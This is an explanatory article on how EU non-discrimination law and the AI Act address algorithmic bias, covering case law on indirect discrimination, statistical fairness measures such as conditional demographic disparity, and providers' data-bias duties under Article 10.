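# How EU law deals with algorithmic bias: the AI Act's bias duties and the law of indirect discrimination

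## Up to 2020: how EU law came to judge neutral rules by their effects

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically gives worse results to some groups of people than to others. Two bodies of European Union law deal with it. Legislators and judges developed non-discrimination law for decisions by humans, and it assesses a practice by its effect on a protected group once the practice is in use. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires the developers of certain systems to examine their data for bias before the systems are used. The Act takes its notion of discrimination from the older law.

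Suppose a company deletes sex from the records of its past hiring decisions, trains a model on them, and uses it to rank new applicants. In those records, applicants with career breaks or part-time jobs were often rejected, and the model learns that pattern. Both are more common among women, so women end up lower in the ranking. Traits that the law protects, such as sex or ethnic origin, are called protected characteristics. An apparently neutral data point that correlates with one of them, such as a career break, is called a proxy.

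Discrimination takes two forms in EU law. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation on the ground of a protected characteristic. A model that took points off applicants for being women would do this. Employers generally cannot justify direct discrimination, outside a few listed exceptions, such as when the job genuinely requires a particular trait. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has an objective justification. The hiring model falls into this second category, whose counterpart in the United States is disparate impact.

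The line between direct and indirect discrimination is less clear than the definitions suggest. In Dekker (1990) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated a refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination, since only women become pregnant. So a proxy that coincides completely with sex may count as sex, but career breaks do not, because men take them too.

Neither definition requires intent. The company in the example may have deleted sex from the data in good faith, but that is not a defence to the claim.

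### The steps of a claim

A claimant first identifies the neutral rule. The directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into national law, call it a "provision, criterion or practice", a phrase broad enough to cover software as well as a height requirement. With the hiring model, the claimant can challenge the whole ranking, the cut-off score below which nobody gets an interview, or a single variable such as career breaks.

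Next comes the affected population, the people to whom the rule applies and whose results the court will count. A lot can hang on this. Say 100 women and 100 men apply, and the model selects 20 women and 30 men for interview. Women then succeed at two thirds of the men's rate. But if only 40 of the women and 60 of the men hold the diploma that the job requires, and everyone selected holds it, the success rate among qualified applicants is 50% for both sexes and the disparity is gone. (The claimant may then turn on the diploma, which is also a neutral rule.)

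Within that population, the court compares the protected group with a comparison group of people in the same situation who lack the characteristic, here the male applicants. No statute fixes how to draw either group. According to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), judges decide the make-up of the groups case by case, and the law deliberately avoids strict statistical thresholds. Later scholars asked whether any statistical measure of fairness can fit such a law.

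The claimant must then show a particular disadvantage. A 1997 directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases still required that a rule disadvantage a "substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The test in directives from 2000 on is whether the rule "would put" the group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant can now win without statistics where the rule obviously disadvantages one group more, and a court can act before anyone has counted the people harmed. Claimants still usually rely on statistics where the disadvantage is less obvious, and it is rarely obvious when a model weighs hundreds of variables.

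If the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, she has a prima facie case. The burden of proof then moves to the defendant, who can contest the figures or justify the rule.

The test for justification comes from a case about a German department store that excluded part-time workers from its occupational pension scheme. A rule about working hours doesn't mention sex, but it mostly affects women. According to Brightmine's *Bilka-Kaufhaus GmbH v Weber von Hartz* (1986), the Court of Justice held that such an exclusion breaches the treaty's equal pay rule if it affects significantly more women than men, unless the employer shows objective reasons unrelated to sex. Courts still apply the test reproduced in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, which requires the employer's measures to meet a real need of the business and to be appropriate and necessary for achieving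 their aim.

An employer using the hiring model can easily show a real need, since any employer needs to find people who will do the job well. It is harder to show that the model is appropriate, because a model trained on past hiring decisions predicts whom the company used to hire, not who will work well. Showing that it is necessary is harder still, because the claimant can point to another selection method, or another version of the same model, that performs as well and harms women less.

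### What the Court has done with numbers

The Court of Justice's longest treatment of statistics is *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). Two British women lost their jobs in 1991, each after about fifteen months. A 1985 order protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years of continuous employment, and the women argued that fewer women than men could meet that condition.

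The participants in the case proposed different thresholds. The two women argued that anything beyond a minimal difference should be enough if there were reliable figures for the entire workforce over a long period. The British government proposed a "markedly different impact", and the European Commission proposed statistical significance. The Court of Justice kept to its earlier formula, under which the national court must ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men can satisfy the condition. It added that a smaller gap might also be enough if the figures showed "a lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity over a long period".

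The Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Comparing the numbers of men and women is not enough, because those depend on how many of each are in work. The Court then looked only at those who qualified, who in 1985 were 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women. On its face, the gap did not seem considerable.

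The gap looks larger when measured by failure rates. 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed to qualify, so women were almost 1.4 times as likely as men to lose out, even though their success rate was 89% of the men's. A designer or litigant who may choose between these two measures of the same data therefore has considerable influence over the result.

The case then returned to the House of Lords, the UK's highest court at the time. In *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), the court also considered figures for later years. The gap had stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 percentage points from 1985 to 1990, and was still 7.1 points in 1991. Three of the five judges thought such a steady gap across a whole national workforce was considerable, and two disagreed. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion for the three, placed the figures "in borderline country"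 and accepted that people might reach different conclusions when applying such an imprecise criterion.

The women still lost, because the House of Lords found the rule justified. The Court of Justice had accepted that encouraging employers to recruit was a legitimate aim and had warned that "mere generalisations" about a rule's effect on recruitment were not enough. But it had required the state to show only that it could reasonably consider the means suitable, which is easier to satisfy than the Bilka test for a private employer. The House of Lords found just enough evidence to support the government's view. Lord Nicholls added that a rule which is lawful when a government adopts it can become unlawful if it does not produce the promised benefits, so the government must monitor how it works.

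Two years before *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice had used a much rougher method in *Gerster v Freistaat Bayern* (1997). A Bavarian tax official who worked half of normal hours had applied for promotion. The state's rules counted each year at those hours as two thirds of a year's service, so colleagues with more credited service ranked ahead of her. In her department 87% of part-time staff were women, and the German court found that this was typical of the Bavarian civil service. That was enough for the Court of Justice to hold that the rule in principle discriminated against women, and it left the state to justify the rule before the German court. The state argued that part-timers take longer to acquire the skills for a higher post. The Court refused to accept this as a general truth and said it had to be true of the actual work.

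The 87% covers only the people whom the rule disadvantaged, so it leaves out how many women worked full time. If women had made up 87% of the entire service, the same figure would have shown no disparity. Nobody suggested that this was so in Bavaria, and the outcome was probably right, but the method was weaker than the one the Court later recommended.

Public statistics were available in both cases, but someone rejected by a private company usually has none. *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, illustrates the problem. Ms Meister, a Russian engineer then in her forties or older, applied twice for a post as an experienced software developer in Germany. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving reasons. She suspected discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked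 to see the file of the person who got the job.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a rejected applicant cannot demand the employer's information to build her case, although national law may let her prove discrimination by any means, including statistics. The national court may count a refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that point to discrimination. In this case, it could also consider that the company had not invited the applicant to an interview even though it did not dispute her expertise. This gives some help to a claimant who already suspects discrimination. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, people disadvantaged by an algorithm may never learn that it happened, which leaves them with no basis for starting a claim.

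### Who has protection in hiring and in credit

A claim must also rest on a characteristic that the law protects in the field concerned. Four directives set the EU minimum, which covers a much wider range of characteristics in employment than in banking.

| Characteristic | Employment | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes (Directive 2006/54) | Yes (Directive 2004/113) |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes (Directive 2000/43) | Yes (Directive 2000/43) |
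| Religion or belief | Yes (Directive 2000/78) | No |
| Disability | Yes (Directive 2000/78) | No |
| Age | Yes (Directive 2000/78) | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes (Directive 2000/78) | No |

Member states may go further than the EU minimum, and some have. The EU has now raised that minimum for credit. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, applies to consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and to "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not to mortgages. Its non-discrimination clause, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023), requires states to ensure that credit conditions do not discriminate against legal residents of the Union on grounds of nationality, place of residence or any ground referred to in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 covers every row of the table and adds other grounds, including language, social origin and property.

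Lenders can hardly ignore property, which may be one reason for the exception that lets them offer different conditions where "objective criteria" duly justify them. Unlike the older directives, the clause does not distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. A bank could try to argue that age is an objective criterion because repayment rates differ by age, and the text does not clearly rule this out.

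States had to adopt their national rules under the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Portugal and fifteen other states missed the first deadline, and on 1 October 2026 the Commission gave them two more months to transpose the directive, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The rules still took effect on 20 November, as Πιτσιλλούδης (2026) reported from Brussels in *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις*. The delay matters to borrowers because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has turned it into national law.

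### Two early decisions on automated systems

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him, and he asked why. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ordered the company to stop using its scoring method.

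The tribunal decided the case in March 2018. The company's statistical score used gender, age, language and place of residence, and nobody had assessed the man's own finances. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and backed its order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

This case is a precedent on algorithmic bias, and is often cited as one, but it is not a precedent for the hiring model. The protected characteristics were inputs to the score, so nobody had to look for proxies or compare success rates. Classifying the treatment as direct discrimination also largely rules out the defence that the group averages were accurate. The Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in Test-Achats (2011), when it struck down a clause that let insurers keep pricing by sex on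 the basis of actuarial data. Of the four characteristics in the Finnish score, the EU directives of the time protected only sex in the field of credit, so protection for the other three depended on Finnish law.

The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* records that the Finnish data protection authority also ordered the company to tell a complainant the logic of its automated decisions and their consequences for the applicant. The complainant thus obtained under data protection law some of the kind of information that Ms Meister had been refused under non-discrimination law.

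The Bologna court's order of 31 December 2020 is closer to the hiring model. Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary let its riders book work sessions through an algorithm called Frank. According to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, each rider had a score for reliability and participation. Riders with high scores chose their sessions first, and those at the bottom had little chance of booking any. The reason for an absence did not affect the score, so a rider who stayed away to strike or to look after a sick child lost standing just like one who had no good reason.

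Trade unions brought the case and won. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Workers' Rights* (2022) classifies the wrong as indirect collective discrimination, which fits the definition well because one rule applied to everybody but put a heavier burden on people with a protected reason to be absent. The directives do not name strikers, so the claim depended on reading "belief" in employment equality law to include trade union commitment. Purificato defends that reading in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* and notes that the court declared the booking system "potentially" discriminatory. The unions argued from the design of the score to its predictable effect, so they did not need a table of outcomes like the one in Seymour-Smith. They could argue this way because they knew what the score measured, which applicants facing a hidden ranking would not know.

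Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system almost two months before the order. The court still awarded 50,000 euros in damages and required the company to publicise the decision (IOE, *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*).

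## 2020 to 2024: can a statistical measure capture what EU courts mean by discrimination?

By 2020 computer scientists had proposed many fairness metrics, formulas that compare how a model treats different groups. A developer trying to comply with the law would want to know which formula to use and what value to reach. Wachter and colleagues argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (a 2020 preprint, published in a law journal in 2021) that EU law contains no such formula and should not contain one. They did propose a statistic, but for a more limited purpose.

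### Why no formula can decide a case

EU judges decide case by case whom to compare, what evidence to admit and how large a gap must be to suggest discrimination. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality".

The group a court should compare depends on whom the disputed rule covers. The Court of Justice once rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany. In Gerster, it accepted Bavarian figures because the rule covered only the Bavarian civil service. An algorithm's reach is harder to determine. If Amazon uses one to filter applications for a job advertised worldwide, a court could base the comparison on the world's workforce, all applicants, or only qualified applicants.

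Judges also decide which characteristics can be considered together. In Parris (2016), a man challenged a pension rule that gave his civil partner a survivor's pension only if they had formed the partnership before he turned 60. He could not have done so because the law did not yet provide for civil partnerships. The Court considered age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to combine them. A developer who tests a model for bias against older gay men is therefore testing for a combined form of discrimination that the Court has so far declined to recognise.

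The evidence the Court requires varies just as much. In Schnorbus (2000), it found without statistics that a preference for applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women, since Germany conscripted only men. But in Jyske Finans (2017), where a lender demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU, the Court would not presume that country of birth indicates ethnic origin.

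EU case law does not define the size of the gap precisely enough to program a threshold. Judgments refer to "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. The Court has found it sufficient that women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected, while an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably not be enough.

Wachter and colleagues do not consider the flexibility a defect. They argue that judges have the democratic legitimacy to decide how much inequality is too much, and that a developer who fixes a threshold in code takes that decision away from them. But they also warn that where the law prescribes no measure, a company can choose the one that makes its system look fairest.

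Their second argument is that victims of algorithmic discrimination may not know they have a case. An employee can hear a manager's prejudiced remarks or see which colleagues get promoted, but an online applicant sees neither the other applicants nor the rule. Judges also have less common knowledge to rely on, since most people know that part-time work correlates with sex, but few know what a pattern of clicks correlates with. Courts have often handled complicated systems by splitting them into separate rules and judging each by common sense, but it may not be possible to split a model that combines hundreds of variables that way.

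### Two tests in the case law

Since intuition no longer suffices, Wachter and colleagues expect courts to rely more on statistics, and they examine which ones courts already use. They define two quantities:

- A is the protected group's share of the people who got the advantage, such as a job.
- D is the protected group's share of the people who did not.

Demographic disparity exists when D is greater than A. The paper also finds a second test, negative dominance, implicit in many judgments. It requires D to be above 50% and A to be below 50%, so the protected group must be a majority of those disadvantaged and a minority of those advantaged. The 87% in Gerster meets the first condition, and the second is assumed.

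The two tests usually agree for women, because women are about half the population, but they diverge for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees adopts a rule that disadvantages all 10 black employees. Demographic disparity persists until the rule also disadvantages all 100 white employees. Negative dominance disappears once the rule disadvantages 10 white employees, because black employees are then only half of those disadvantaged. The company can therefore pass the negative dominance test while harming every black employee and only a tenth of the white ones.

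A ban on beards at work is a more realistic example. About 37% of British men had facial hair and 0.8% of people in England and Wales were Sikh, so Sikhs would be only about 2% of the men whom the ban excludes, and negative dominance would not detect the harm to them. A defendant could also avoid detection by splitting a group up. An employer that disadvantages women could report black, white and Asian women separately, and none of the three might reach 50% of the people disadvantaged.

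The authors conclude that courts should drop negative dominance and use demographic disparity, which fits the comparison that the Court recommended in Seymour-Smith. Simple algebra shows why it fits. Let b and w be the numbers of black and white winners, and b′ and w′ the numbers of black and white losers. If black people make up the same share of winners as of losers, then b/w = b′/w′. It follows that b/(b + b′) = w/(w + w′), so black and white people succeed at the same rate.

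A court can use this to establish whether a gap exists, but not whether it is large enough to matter. If equal numbers of men and women were in work, the Seymour-Smith percentages would mean that women made up 47% of those who qualified and 58% of those who did not. Those figures meet both tests, yet the Court thought the gap did not look considerable. How the gap is expressed also matters. In the beard example, D exceeds A by only two percentage points although the rule excludes every bearded Sikh, so a judge who subtracted one share from the other would bring back the bias against small groups.

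### Berkeley and the conditional measure

A raw disparity may have an innocent explanation. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied in 1975. Wachter and colleagues rework publicly available admissions figures for six Berkeley departments that the university did not name.

| Department | Applicants | Share admitted | Women among the admitted (A) | Women among the rejected (D) |
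|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 64% | 15% | 6% |
| B | 545 | 61% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 918 | 35% | 63% | 66% |
| D | 792 | 34% | 49% | 47% |
| E | 584 | 25% | 64% | 68% |
| F | 714 | 6% | 52% | 47% |
| All six | 4,486 | 38% | 32% | 46% |

Across the six departments, women were 32% of the admitted and 46% of the rejected. This is a clear demographic disparity but not negative dominance, because 46% is less than half. Within departments, the pattern mostly disappears. Half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Women applied mainly to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

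An average of the departmental shares, weighted by each department's number of applicants, shows that women make up 42% of the admitted and 40% of the rejected, so the disparity against them disappears.

This is conditional demographic disparity (CDD), which compares D with A among people who share some attribute R, here the department they applied to. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders had proposed the underlying idea in 2013, and statisticians had used it for decades before that. Wachter and colleagues offer CDD only as evidence, whereas computer scientists often turn such a comparison into a test that a model passes or fails. They want companies to produce the figures routinely, so that claimants, regulators and judges start from the same numbers. A court would still decide which attribute is reasonable to condition on and how much disparity is too much.

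They also prefer plain percentages to tests of statistical significance. When a system assesses millions of people, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. And anyone who searches through enough combinations of attributes will find some subgroup that, by chance, looks disadvantaged.

An average can still hide differences between departments. The two-point advantage for women at Berkeley comes entirely from department A, to which only 108 women applied. Without that department, the weighted shares are both 49%. In departments C and E, which received more than half of the women's applications, women did slightly worse than men. Those gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a judge would do well to ask for each department's figures as well as the average.

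### What the condition takes for granted

The main difficulty with CDD is choosing R. In an example using the hiring model from the previous section, 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men have had a career break. The model selects half of the applicants without a break and a tenth of those with one, so women are 42.5% of the selected and 55% of the rejected. Conditioning on career breaks makes this disparity disappear, because career breaks are the proxy through which the model disadvantages women. Among applicants without a break, women are 40% of both the selected and the rejected, and among those with a break they are 80% of both.

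Nobody would knowingly accept that condition, but less obvious ones raise the same problem. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that choosing a conditional metric involves judging which differences may justify a disparity. In a lawsuit, that judgment belongs to the stage of objective justification, where the defendant bears the burden of proof. If the parties condition the figures at the outset, the claimant may fail to establish a prima facie case, and the defendant then never has to justify anything. Wachter and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe the departmental figures as a justification for the raw disparity. A sensible precaution would be to give the court both the raw and the conditioned figures and leave the defendant to justify the condition.

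Conditioning can also hide unfairness that arose earlier. The Berkeley figures do not show why so few women applied to departments A and B. If schools or the departments themselves had discouraged women from applying, conditioning on department would treat the resulting low number of applications as neutral.

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) divides fairness metrics into two classes by how they treat inherited inequality. A bias-preserving metric takes past decisions as its standard. It might require a hiring model to make errors equally often for women and men, where an error is any departure from the company's old decisions. A bias-transforming metric compares the model's decisions for each group, whatever the old records contain. The paper argues that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as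 treating people alike. A company that chooses a bias-preserving metric may therefore produce prima facie discrimination and have to justify its choice.

*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) reports that they class CDD as bias-transforming. That label is only half right, because CDD does not treat old decisions as correct but does accept any inequality already in the variable it conditions on.

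Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also tested the measure. They trained models on three American datasets, enforced demographic parity (equal rates of favourable outcomes for both groups) more and more strictly, and checked how CDD changed. The table gives their results for race as ratios, where 1 means equality and 0 means complete disparity.

| What the model predicts | Condition for CDD | Demographic parity, before and after | CDD, before and after |
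|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Prior convictions | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| High income | Education | 0.39 → 0.73 | 0.07 → 0.49 |
| Admission to law school | Grades | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

In the income and law school data, both measures improved. In the reoffending data, the correction that brought the races closer overall pushed them further apart among people with similar records. Black and white defendants in the data had different numbers of prior convictions, so a model could equalise the overall rates only by treating people with the same record differently. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the convictions reflect conduct or uneven policing, which a formula cannot determine. The experiment is a limited guide to EU law because the researchers chose the conditions arbitrarily, without legal experts, and no court was involved, but it shows that a developer may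 have to choose between the two measures.

### Why good figures are not a defence

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues would still like legislators to set a numerical margin. Developers who stayed within it would be presumed to comply, and those who exceeded it would be presumed to have discriminated. Developers would welcome the clarity, but the final AI Act prescribes no metric or margin. Weerts and colleagues give reasons to think that a margin would fit the case law badly. They write that the law is "not a decision tree" and discuss several judgments in which equal figures would not have been enough.

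These metrics don't measure how a company reaches equality. The company with 110 employees could eliminate its disparity by disadvantaging all 100 white employees too, and every metric in this section would then show perfect equality. In Cresco (2019), however, the Court held that an employer with a discriminatory rule on religious holidays had to extend the benefit to the workers who lacked it, and could not cure the discrimination by withdrawing it from those who had it.

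Another way to equalise the figures is to give women a lower cut-off score than men, which makes sex an input to the decision. EU law permits but does not require measures that favour a disadvantaged group. In Kalanke (1995) and Marschall (1997), the Court allowed only flexible quotas, which leave room to consider the individual candidate. An automatic adjustment that guarantees a good CDD figure could therefore be unlawful.

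The same gap can also be easier or harder to justify depending on which group it disadvantages, and a statistic that treats men and women symmetrically cannot capture this. YS v NK (2020) concerned a cut to large company pensions that mostly affected older men. The Advocate General reasoned that men were over-represented among the recipients because they had earned more and held more management posts, and that the requirements for justifying the cut were lower because it did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes.

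All of this counts against treating a good CDD figure as proof that a system is lawful, but it does not refute Wachter and colleagues, who never made that claim.

### Do some algorithms discriminate directly?

The discussion so far has assumed that biased algorithms discriminate indirectly. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenged that assumption in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022). Whether the discrimination is direct or indirect matters because a company generally cannot justify direct discrimination, however accurate or profitable its model is.

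The three restated and developed the argument with a computer scientist in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two kinds of direct discrimination in the case law. Inherent discrimination occurs when the decision-maker uses a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, such as pregnancy in *Dekker*. Subjective discrimination occurs when the characteristic influences the decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. Judges have identified subjective discrimination by intuition. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* finds no clear test in their decisions that could be applied to a machine, so it concentrates on inherent discrimination.

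They propose two conditions. First, the model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the characteristic (proxy capacity). Second, it must apply that criterion in a way that leads to worse treatment (proxy use). The second condition matters because data often contain information that a model ignores. For example, a photograph reveals skin colour, but a model that analyses photographs does not necessarily base its decisions on skin colour.

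Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or an all-women's college. Amazon said it never used the tool, but suppose that a European employer did. Only women have attended an all-women's college, though most women have not. Similarly, only women can become pregnant, and in Dekker the Court found that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant. On this reasoning, marking down graduates of all-women's colleges would also be direct discrimination, and the employer could not defend it by showing that the model predicts well.

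The argument is convincing for criteria like these, but it is hard to say how far it extends. It does not cover career breaks, for example. In Jyske Finans the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin, and Weerts and colleagues admit that the Court has drawn this line inconsistently. They present their test as a way to recognise the clearest cases, and warn that a model that passes it may still discriminate directly.

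Wachter and colleagues wrote their article before this challenge, but it contains part of a reply. They expect direct discrimination by automated systems to be rare, because the law already guards sensitive data closely and AI is good at finding new proxies. They could add that statistics help in direct cases too, for instance by showing that a company never hires members of some group. But a company that relied on CDD alone could miss direct discrimination altogether. An employer might select women and men at equal rates overall while its model gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges, and one of those graduates would have a claim even though D equals A.

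Kelly-Lyth went further on her own in *Algorithmic Discrimination at Work* (2023). She argued that existing European equality law is robust, that most of its gaps predate algorithms, and that careful judges can resolve the questions that seem new. A Dutch case from 2022 supports her view. A student complained that the face recognition in her university's exam software often failed to detect her, apparently because of her dark skin. As Weerts and colleagues recount, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found a prima facie case of indirect race discrimination. The institute relied on her experience and published research on face recognition, and she did not need CDD or figures on the university's own students. The university then had to prove that it had not broken the law.

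But the student could see the software fail, whereas an applicant who ends up low in a ranking sees no sign of a fault. Wachter and colleagues could accept everything Kelly-Lyth says about the content of the law and still make this point. They, too, want judges to keep their discretion, but they argue that good law does little for people who cannot tell that they have a claim. They therefore want companies to test their systems regularly, without waiting for a claim.

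To compute A and D, a company must know or infer the sex, ethnic origin or disability of the people it has assessed, but European data protection law is meant to keep the collection of sensitive data to a minimum. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge in their last footnote that recommending CDD means asking companies to hold some of these data, and that this is not "a neutral request".

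## 2021 to 2026: the AI Act makes providers look for bias in advance

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require some companies to look for bias before anyone complained. The proposal followed the pattern of EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a medical device meets certain requirements before selling it. The requirements for risky AI systems included examining the data for "possible biases", but the draft did not specify which biases counted.

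The wording became more specific during the negotiations. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes early drafts that hardly mentioned individual rights. In 2022 the Council, which represents the national governments, added a duty to consider risks to fundamental rights. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements for hiring and credit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

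In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the bias requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June 2026 as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The resulting regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, and moved it to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, providers of hiring and credit systems do not yet have to meet the requirements.

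### Which systems the Act covers

The main requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and others because Annex III of the Act lists their use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act as amended, gives the entries on work and credit as follows.

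| Field | Intended uses that make a system high-risk |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruiting or selecting people, in particular targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates |
| Managing workers | Deciding on working terms, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits; monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour |
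| Credit | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except when the system serves to detect financial fraud |

If a lender's fraud detector flags people with foreign names more often, they may be refused a loan, just as they might be for a low credit score. Because of the fraud exception, the detector is not high-risk under this entry, but non-discrimination law still applies to it.

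Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A program that converts CVs to a common format could qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job profiles them, so its provider cannot use the exemption.

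Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. The Commission wanted to stop requiring those who claim it to register their systems in a public database. According to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by the digital rights network EDRi and its partners, the final law still requires registration, but the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption.

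### What Article 10 requires

The duty to look for bias falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company that uses the system is the deployer. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool is a deployer, while an employer that builds its own tool and uses it is both provider and deployer.

Article 10 applies to the data a provider uses to train, tune and test a model. Under paragraph 2(f), the provider must examine these data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Paragraph 2(g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Under paragraph 3, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under paragraph 4,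 they must also take account of the setting in which the system will operate, so a provider cannot assume that a tool trained on American CVs will work well in Portugal.

The Act does not define "bias", and Article 10 sets no metric or threshold for it. Meding reads the article as a rule about inputs, under which a provider must examine its data, while the model's decisions remain largely a matter for non-discrimination law. The Act expressly regulates biased outputs only in Article 15(4), which covers systems that continue to learn in use and could learn from their own biased outputs.

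This reading fits the wording of Article 10, but the provider's task is broader. The technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. A provider can hardly do either without examining its model's decisions, though it does not have to reach any particular result.

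For hiring and credit systems, providers assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. National market surveillance authorities can check the systems afterwards, and for banks this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. For example, the AI Office would supervise a CV-ranking tool that a large AI company built on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise the same tool if a start-up built it on another company's model.

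A provider that breaches these requirements risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The people the system disadvantaged receive none of this money, and the Act gives them no claim for damages.

### Which biases do the most harm?

A provider can check fairly easily whether women or older people are missing from its data, but an experiment suggests that this may not be the most important check. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data from seven datasets. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they introduced label bias by changing favourable outcomes for that group to unfavourable ones, as if a prejudiced employer had rejected good candidates. They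 tested the models on unaltered data and repeated each run ten times.

The table shows some of their results. The gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly identifies people who, according to the data, belong in the favourable class. Proxy strength measures how well the other variables predict group membership, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

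| Prediction and groups compared | Gap, no added bias | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Good credit risk, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest disease, men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

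Removing the disadvantaged group usually changed little, although in the income data it did as much harm as changing a fifth of the labels. Label bias did much more damage where group membership could be inferred from strong proxies. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, the gap was smaller in most comparisons with the group left out than with it included, but nearly all of those differences were within the variation between runs.

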